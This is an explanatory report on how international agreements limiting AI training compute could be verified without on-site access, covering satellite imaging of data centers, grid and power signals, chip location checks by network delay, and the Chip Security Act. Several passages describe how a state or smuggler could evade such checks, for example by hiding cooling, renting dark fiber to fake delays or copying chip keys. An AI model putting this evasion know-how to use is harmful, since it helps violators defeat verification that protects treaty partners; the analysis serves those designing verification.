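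An address that a database assigns to Iran can stay online during a shutdown because it belongs to a server abroad. Similarly, a company registered in one country can rent chips in another, so verifiers would have to establish where the chips are before deciding which country's commitments apply to them.

When signals disagree, at least one is wrong or measures something other than the observer assumed, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found out which by sending thousands of additional queries over the public internet, without asking Iran. A verifier who found a mismatch between a data center's power use and its declared workload would usually need the operator's cooperation to investigate. So before any dispute arises, an agreement would have to give verifiers the right to make additional measurements.

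## What can be seen of AI training from outside a data center?

Iran's internet routes revealed little about whether Iranians were online. A data center's public connection reveals even less about the work inside, because the chips in a training run exchange nearly all their data with each other over cables within the site.

For a model of a trillion numbers, the corrections that the chips combine at each step come to two terabytes, at two bytes each. An external connection of 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds to carry them, while the whole step should take only a few seconds. Operators therefore pack the chips close together. Copper cables between racks reach about three meters and the usual optical ones about 50, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

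Much less data has to pass through the building's external link. Twenty trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one) take up 80 terabytes at four bytes each. A 100-megabit line could deliver that in 74 days, or the operator could bring it in on disks. Only a run split between several sites would send large amounts of training traffic outside, over links that a verifier might ask to monitor.

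### The internet signals, one at a time

A hundred thousand chips can train a model without any routing announcement, because they can exchange data using private addresses that never appear in the internet's routing tables. A cloud company can put a new site behind addresses it has announced for years, and a secret site can use a leased line with no announcement of its own. A newly announced address range might hint at a new data center, but it would look the same whether the building held web servers or AI chips.

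Probes and scans reach only the machines an operator exposes, such as a firewall or a login server. These machines reply equally often whether the chips behind them are training or switched off.

A badly configured server would be an exception. If an operator left a cluster's control panel open to the internet, a scan could reveal the number of chips and the names of the jobs. An open inference server could reveal which model it runs. But an operator with something to hide has the most reason to avoid this mistake, and a control panel is easy to fake.

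A cluster with no infected or misconfigured machines sends no traffic to a network telescope before or during a training run. If a worm infected one of its servers, the stray traffic would show that the server was on and connected, but not what its chips were doing.

Service logs are the closest to useful. Servers look up domain names, fetch software updates and download data, and the companies that provide those services can record the requests. A burst of AI software downloads by one block of IP addresses would be a lead. However, the operator can keep its own copies of the software or fetch them through another network, and much of this software is used for both training and inference.

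All four signals could show that a site had lost its connection, if the site already had a public footprint. They would not show that a training run had stopped, because the chips can keep working through a network outage if the data is already in the building. A power failure would stop both the chips and the connection, but from outside it could look identical to a network outage.

### What satellite images showed at Horinger

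The buildings are harder to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of the site's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-story buildings. The North zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and one building there has no discernible cooling equipment. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. They therefore concluded that the North zone probably holds few powerful AI chips.

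That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling. The researchers estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that these buildings could supply 286 megawatts (MW) to computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts", which indicate movement. A satellite can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in operation.

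The images don't show the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred those from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that four months pass between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B model. That amounts to 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW as the power for this operating part of the site. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

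The upper end of the Horinger range is nearly four times the lower end, but the estimate is still precise enough to show whether the site could exceed some compute limits. At 10^15 operations a second per H100-equivalent and 40% use, the site could reach 10^26 operations in 36 days, or in 80 days at the low end of the range and 21 at the high end. It could therefore exceed a limit of 10^26 operations within three months. The fans don't show whether it has done so, because they also turn when the chips run finished models.

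Analysts had to rely on the companies to learn what kind of work the data centers do. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and inference with large models. VNET, which operates another site in Inner Mongolia, says that site handles training-related requests. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the site's capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance.

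### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then estimates the power available for computing:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their total cooling capacity, as estimated by the model, is 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW using standard conversions.

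Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. When it compared the model with other references, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for an estimate of 100 MW means about 71 to 140 MW. The real errors may be larger, because Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit these same references.

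Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by applying its cooling-tower model to units it later learned were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes the image analysis harder for others to check than the arithmetic.

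The estimate also depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's formula, Horinger's 170 MW could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents if the site used Nvidia B200 chips drawing 1.2 kilowatts each, two and a half times the estimate for Huawei's chips. Horinger's owner is known, which helps identify the chips, but a verifier might have to guess the chip type at a hidden site.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. This coverage is weak evidence of how well the method would find secret sites, because most of the search starts from company announcements, news, permits and existing databases. For example, the researchers found Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, by starting from press reports. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land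 and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the press reports, they would have had to search a much larger area.

### How small can a hidden site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible evidence changes as a site shrinks. The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need to reach three possible limits, again assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% use.

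| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

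Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Breaking a 10^26 limit would take either a site that satellites can probably find or a very long training run. A site that looks like the back of a supermarket would be enough to break a 10^24 limit.

The estimate that satellite images can reveal data centers above about 10 MW is based on a test of an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier detected every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish an exact limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller data centers. None of the operators in the test were trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if operators did try, nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000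 H100-equivalents.

Searching for small AI data centers by their cooling towers alone would produce many false alarms. A building of 2,000 square meters can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. But 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, so a search must also look for rarer features, such as an array of towers beside a small building.

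An operator could try to get rid of the visible cooling altogether. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites, but they also suggest how to defeat it: build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues tested the second idea with a simple calculation for a data center on the seabed:

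temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing).

Satellites might detect the heat that a data center releases into water, but only where the water is calm or very shallow. In one estimate, a 200 MW site 100 meters wide, with its heat mixing into ten meters of water, would warm a current of 0.17 meters a second by 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of the sea surface. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the warming would usually be smaller. In a calm lake, a 150 MW site could warm the water by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes.

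Listening works slightly better. A data center's electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect this hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away, which would usually put the microphone inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships' generators and wind farms produce the same hum, so the observer would still have to work out its source.

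The seabed is nevertheless a poor hiding place, because construction and repairs are much more conspicuous than the finished site. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables that a large site needs. Training also requires frequent maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Some common faults require a person to unplug a part or clean a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be an easier place to cheat.

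Watching construction helps only if someone is watching at the time. A cable laid before an agreement came into force might attract no attention.

### Could the power grid give a run away?

Chips in an underground hall still need electricity. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 150 MW, according to Teague and colleagues, and its consumption doesn't fall at night as an office building's does. An electricity company could look for this pattern in its customers' records.

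Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also draw steady power around the clock, so the pattern is not unique to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A small AI site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of similar commercial customers. A state could also refuse to share the records, or put the data center inside a power plant, where its consumption might never appear on a customer's bill.

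Sensors on the grid could make records unnecessary. All generators on a connected alternating-current grid turn in step, at 50 or 60 cycles a second, and slow down slightly when demand rises. A sensor plugged into an ordinary wall socket can measure this change from hundreds of kilometers away. The regular rise and fall in a training run's power demand should in principle leave a faint ripple in the grid's frequency.

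A standard approximation shows how faint. If a site's power rises and falls by ΔP around its average, c times a second, the frequency moves up and down by about

f·ΔP / (4π·H·S·c),

where f is the normal frequency, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored rotational energy could supply that capacity. On a grid with 500,000 MW of generators, H = 4 and f = 60, a swing of 50 MW either way once a second would move the frequency by 0.00012 hertz. Everyday mismatches between supply and demand move it by a hundred times as much or more. On an isolated grid with 20,000 MW, the same site would cause a ripple of 0.003 hertz.

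Averaging over many cycles could reveal a regular ripple that is much weaker than the background. But the cadence differs between runs, ripples from several data centers on the same grid would overlap, and an operator could smooth the swings with batteries. The grid's frequency is also almost the same everywhere on it, so one distant sensor couldn't locate the source. Voltage changes are stronger near the site, so an observer would need sensors in the right area. The formula ignores the grid's natural oscillations, which could amplify a swing of matching frequency.

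Interruptions to a training run would be easier to notice than its cadence. If a fault stopped a run on 100,000 chips, much of the 150 MW load could disappear within seconds. The local electricity company would see the drop on its meters. To a distant observer, the drop could just as well be a factory shutting down, although a load that stopped and restarted every few hours might deserve a closer look.

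For these reasons, distant grid sensors look more useful for checking a suspected site, particularly on a small grid, than for finding an unknown one. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's total energy use could give a rough estimate of how much computing it does. They warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

### Following chips, money and people

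Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. Five of them require little or no access to the suspected country:

| Method | What it could reveal | How a violator might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Go underground or hide the cooling |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Mask the use or build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | More imported chips than declared sites need | Make chips at home or use older ones |
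| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and forbidden work | Keep the group small and secretive |

Three others are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would use chips that could report their location or any forbidden use. All five need the consent of either the suspected state or the chip manufacturers.

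*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that verifiers concentrate on tracking chips rather than count on detecting secret data centers. A developer could split a training run among sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, so finding only the largest data centers may not be enough. Chips also come from few sources. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

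Tracking new chips doesn't locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after researchers had traced as many owners as they could. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a high one, about nine times the number of chips estimated to be operating at Horinger.

People can reveal what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of n people independently had a probability p of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

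1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1%, the chance of detection is 94% for 287 people but only 26% for a team of 30. The real chance could be much lower, because a state can vet and threaten everyone involved, so their decisions would not be independent. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person contact between employees and verifiers to make such suppression harder. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

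Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to check compliance without the others. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, because they cover too little or are too easy to evade.

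Of the six layers, intelligence work can most clearly operate without the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues consider its effectiveness unclear, as they do for whistleblowers and interviews. But there is a precedent for relying on it, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

The supplements may still help indirectly. A state that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, which adds people who might reveal the project.

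The table compares what each source could contribute without access to the site.

| Signal | Does a site exist? | Where are the chips? | What kind of work? | How much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing announcements | Weak hint | No | No | No |
| Probes and scans | Only if the site exposes a machine | Rarely | Only through an exposed server | Only through an exposed server |
| Telescope traffic | Only if a machine sends stray traffic | No | No | No |
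| Service logs | Possible hint | Possible hint | Weak hint | No |
| Satellite and thermal images | Usually above about 10 MW, if not concealed | Likely building, but not the chips themselves | No | Capacity, not use |
| Electricity records | Large steady loads | Customer's address | Weak hint | Rough upper limit |
| Distant grid sensors | Possibly on a small grid | Only with sensors nearby | Possible cadence | No |
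| Chip sales, customs and finance | Indirect evidence | Often the owner, less often the site | No | Upper limit from the number of chips |
| Insiders and intelligence | Yes, if a source knows | Yes, if a source knows | Yes, if a source knows | Possibly |

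## Can network delay show where AI chips are?

Satellite images can at best show which building probably holds the chips. Internet researchers have a method that could check where the chips themselves are, provided the chips reply. They time how long a machine takes to reply and calculate its maximum possible distance. This method carries over to AI compute more directly than any other internet method, because the signals, the cables and some of the measuring stations are the same.

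### How a reply limits the distance

The method needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key stored on the chip and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, whereas in ordinary probing any machine at the address can reply. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

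Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go out and back, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. This delay includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each extra millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit.

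The delay to one landmark places a machine within a circle on the map, and delays to several landmarks place it where the circles overlap. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark. That machine has to be roughly in Belgium.

An operator can hold a reply back but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the cable may take a detour or the operator may have added the delay. Delay measurements can therefore show that a chip is not in China only by showing that it is close to a landmark somewhere else.

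### How many proxies were where they claimed to be?

Weinberg came to the subject through censorship research, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A VPN service sends its customers' traffic through its own servers, called proxies, so that a customer appears to be in the proxy's country. Weinberg used a proxy supposedly in Saudi Arabia to test gambling sites, but the expected block page never appeared because the proxy was actually in Germany.

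The team then tested 2,269 proxies from seven VPN services, which together advertised servers in 222 countries and territories. At least a third of the proxies were not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. One service claimed to have servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and North Korea was among the places it listed. Many of the proxies were really in countries with cheap, reliable hosting, such as Germany and the Czech Republic. Databases that match IP addresses to places tended to contain the same false locations.

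Weinberg and colleagues took their landmarks from RIPE Atlas, the network of measuring devices that also served as a reference for outage detection. They first measured delays to three landmarks on each continent to identify the proxy's continent, and then to 25 randomly chosen landmarks there. About 90% of the proxies ignored probes, so the researchers connected to the landmarks through the proxies. The measured time then included the trip from their own computer to the proxy, which they had to estimate and subtract.

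Detours can add thousands of kilometers to a packet's path, and a busy router can delay the packet for any length of time. Both make the circles larger. The results were also less precise where all the landmarks were far away. Weinberg and colleagues found that simpler formulas worked better worldwide than those that try to narrow the area by estimating a minimum distance as well as a maximum. A minimum distance is unreliable because congestion can make a nearby machine look distant.

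In a later test, IPinfo found false locations at 17 of 20 VPN providers. Two providers advertised servers in Mogadishu, Somalia. IPinfo reports that one server replied to a station in Nice in 0.33 milliseconds and the other to a station in London in 0.37 milliseconds, so they were at most 33 and 37 km from those stations.

These results are encouraging for a verifier, but the VPN companies had only advertised false locations. Neither study reports a company that interfered with the delay measurements, as a chip smuggler might.

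### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers get around the rules by buying through other countries. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed in 2024 using network delay to verify where AI chips are. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* rejects GPS because someone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment, and it may not reach chips inside a data center.

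The proposal includes an example based on real network measurements. A Japanese company buys a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The company either installs the chip in Tokyo or resells it to a Chinese company in Shanghai.

| Chip's real location | One-way time to Osaka | Maximum distance at 200 km per millisecond | Maximum distance at 300 km per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
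| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

A circle of 933 km around Osaka doesn't reach China, so the first chip passes. The second circle covers both Japan and much of China, so the result warrants an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. A chip in Japan with a very poor connection could produce the same delay.

The last column uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which IAPS suggests as a stricter alternative. Radio and laser links can carry signals at almost that speed, so they can beat a limit based on fiber. But Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so at the stricter speed the delay would no longer rule out Shanghai for the chip that really is in Tokyo. IAPS tried this with real data and thinks such failures could occur in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem here, but extra landmarks cost money.

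The route data takes can distort the timing far more than this. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul.

IAPS expected the method to locate chips to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the landmarks and the formula. It thought several dozen landmarks would be enough to enforce export controls and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same range. If the system covered a million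 chips, even the higher figure would be only $12.50 per chip a year.

### How could an operator cheat?

Verifiers can make the circles smaller by using realistic speeds instead of the physical maximum. Weinberg and colleagues calibrated each landmark by timing signals to other machines at known places. For one landmark, the fastest observed speed was equivalent to 93.5 km per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds would then put a machine within 468 km of that landmark instead of 1,000 km.

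However, this smaller limit holds only if the operator uses the ordinary internet. Companies rent out dark fiber, unused cable on which signals can take a direct path without waiting behind other traffic. With a good enough line, a chip almost 1,000 km away could reply within 10 milliseconds and pass as one within 468 km.

IAPS considers a chip that is registered in Gdansk, Poland, but is in Kaliningrad, Russia, about 100 km away. It estimates that a dark-fiber line between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. To tell the cities apart, the time limit for replies to a landmark in Gdansk would have to be less than a millisecond, including signing time.

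Added delay can also mislead a verifier who estimates the chip's most likely position instead of its maximum distance. IAPS cites an experiment in which attackers moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A fixed time limit prevents this, because a chip that replies too late fails the check. An operator could also break into the landmarks. Another study cited by IAPS found that controlling a third of them was enough to shift the result by about 700 km.

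An attacker could also target the secret key. If they copied it from a chip in China to a computer in Osaka, the computer could answer every challenge on time. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Nvidia's documents describe the key as stored inside the processor, where extracting it would take highly specialized tools.

A later plan for implementing the IAPS proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with Weinberg and other internet researchers. It notes that most AI chips can't run the whole exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to pass on the messages. That processor must not be able to sign for the AI chip, or it could stay in Japan and keep answering after the AI chip had gone to China.

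IAPS thinks the method would deter most companies but would not reliably stop a determined state. This weakness matters more for a treaty than for export controls, because a smuggler has to rent a cable and hide the traffic, while a government that breaks a treaty may control the cables, the data center and the land where the nearest landmarks stand.

### What happened in tests?

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) tested a related system in which several thousand computers measured the network delays between them. The median location error was 60 km, which is small enough to identify the country in most places but not always near a border. In simulations, the system still protected against false location claims when a fifth of the computers were malicious.

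In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to locate AI chips they rented from cloud companies. They measured delays to public landmarks and checked whether the results ruled out a list of false locations, such as Tokyo and New York.

| Test | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest circle | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | All listed except Reykjavik |
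| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | All |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | All |

The best location estimate was within 44 km of the claimed data center for the B200 and within 270 km for the V100. The B200 had a landmark close enough for a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, while the V100's nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

A 169th landmark seemed to get a reply from the B200 in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible because the landmark's registered location was too far away. The researchers attributed this to an error in the registered location and discarded the result. Such an error is more harmful than a slow connection because it can place the circle in the wrong part of the world.

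Alpay and Alpay recognized chips by tiny differences in how long the chips took to read their memory, because many rented chips don't give customers access to a signing key. Their guarantee covers only cooperative operators, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against an operator who cheats. Another group has demonstrated a simple version with signing keys on Nvidia H100 chips. Transformer reports that it used rented cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier wouldn't have to build a new network.

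### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia now uses network delay in its own location checks. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary tool that lets customers monitor their chips in different data centers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the location check measures delays to Nvidia's servers and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool will verify chips' identity and location for audits by the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

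EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, by Epoch AI's count.

The Chip Security Act would go further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Delay checks are one option, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists on-site audits and certification by an American company that controls the chips.

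The bill was not yet law in November 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported on November 18 that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December. A House amendment proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's sponsors, would begin with a government assessment of the possible mechanisms (Huizenga, 2026).

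Supporters of the bill argue that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, calls the bill a practical way to close this gap. AI Frontiers adds that location checks might help American companies sell more chips, because the government could approve exports to countries where it now fears smuggling.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, another sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Fleet Intelligence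 has since made it hard to argue that a basic check is impossible, though that doesn't settle whether a smuggler could defeat one.

Opponents also fear that the checks would weaken security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill does not require kill switches or features that disable a chip found in the wrong place. A delay check also doesn't need access to the customer's data. These points answer the fear of deliberate sabotage or spying, but any networked software can contain mistakes. Nvidia worries that foreign customers may distrust tracked chips and buy from competitors such as Huawei.

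CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends delay checks backed up by physical inspections, but warns that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than delay checks did. These results come from a model because nobody has yet run such a system on a large scale. CSET also recommends that an independent organization run the landmarks, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest. Nvidia's current system relies on its own servers.

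Inspections can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. The men allegedly sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied serial numbers. Unlike a visual check, a cryptographic challenge requires a signature that a dummy can't produce.

### What does a location leave open?

A delay check works only if the chip replies. A chip can't reply while it is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship, and much smuggling happens before anyone installs the chips. Broken chips can't reply either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would stop replying each year for innocent reasons, and a smuggler could report stolen chips as broken. To catch this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at random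 to deliver a particular chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

The system also covers only chips whose makers take part. Huawei's chips in Horinger would not respond to an American landmark unless China agreed, and the operator of an undeclared site could keep its chips offline. Under a treaty, each country that makes AI chips would have to add signing keys that the other countries trusted.

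A chip can also do forbidden work without leaving its approved location. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the signature would be valid whether the chips were training a model, answering users or waiting for work. IAPS suggests regulators could look for large groups of chips in the same area as a sign of training. But it admits that this would require locating chips to within a few kilometers, and even then, 10,000 chips in one building could be working on 10,000 separate jobs.

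## Can a power meter tell AI training from other computing?

Ten thousand chips working on separate jobs draw power differently from 10,000 chips training one model. If each chip's power swings by 200 watts and all the chips swing together, the building's load rises and falls by 2 megawatts. If they swing independently, most of the swings cancel out, and the load typically varies by about 20 kilowatts (200 watts times the square root of 10,000). A meter on the building's power supply could therefore show that the chips are working in step, which a location check can't show.

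Operators already know these swings as an engineering problem. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, explains that during training, chips need much more power while computing than while exchanging results. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) adds that inference does not create similar patterns.

Of the ways to check AI compute, a power meter is the most similar to passive outage detection. It sends nothing into the data center and measures a signal that training produces anyway, much as a network telescope records stray traffic. Unlike a telescope, which can be on another continent, the meter has to be at the site. The verifier would clamp an off-chip sensor around a supply cable, and the operator would have to let inspectors in and not tamper with the sensor. The method therefore suits declared data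 centers but can't find hidden ones.

### What would the meter record?

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether power readings can distinguish AI training from other computing. It used simulated readings because companies don't share measurements of whole facilities. Its model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studied whether AI data centers could destabilize power grids.

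In this model, each training step has a computing phase at full power and a communication phase at about 30% less. The computing phase takes 55% to 80% of the step. Each run has its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and individual steps vary in length by about 10%. Ko and Zhu chose this range of rates because grid monitors had linked AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle a second.

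Small differences between training steps average out, but one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift the speed by another 1–2%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore added a slower variation to their simulation, in which the cadence drifts away from its usual value and gradually returns.

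The researchers had to build their own model of inference. When an AI model serves many users, requests constantly join and leave the batch that the chips are processing, so the power fluctuates without a steady rhythm. In the relevant range of frequencies, power fluctuates more in simulated inference than in training, but the fluctuations are spread over the whole range, while in training they are concentrated at one frequency. So the two can't be distinguished by the size of the fluctuations alone.

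The verifier has to decide between two explanations of a power recording. In one, the data center runs its declared inference, along with four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models. In the other, a large undeclared training run has replaced the inference. The small jobs run in both cases and together use a tenth of the peak power, so the verifier can't treat any rhythm in the recording as a violation.

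### Following a rhythm that drifts

A simple test would measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency over the whole recording and look for a peak. If the cadence drifts, the peak spreads out and disappears into the background. The researchers instead adapted a tracker from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
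2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It divides each strength by the frame's median and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency five times as strong as the median scores ln 5, or about 1.6.
4. It looks for the path through the 36 frames that collects the highest total, and subtracts one point each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency.

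The final score is

V = (sum of the scores along the path − number of moves) / number of frames.

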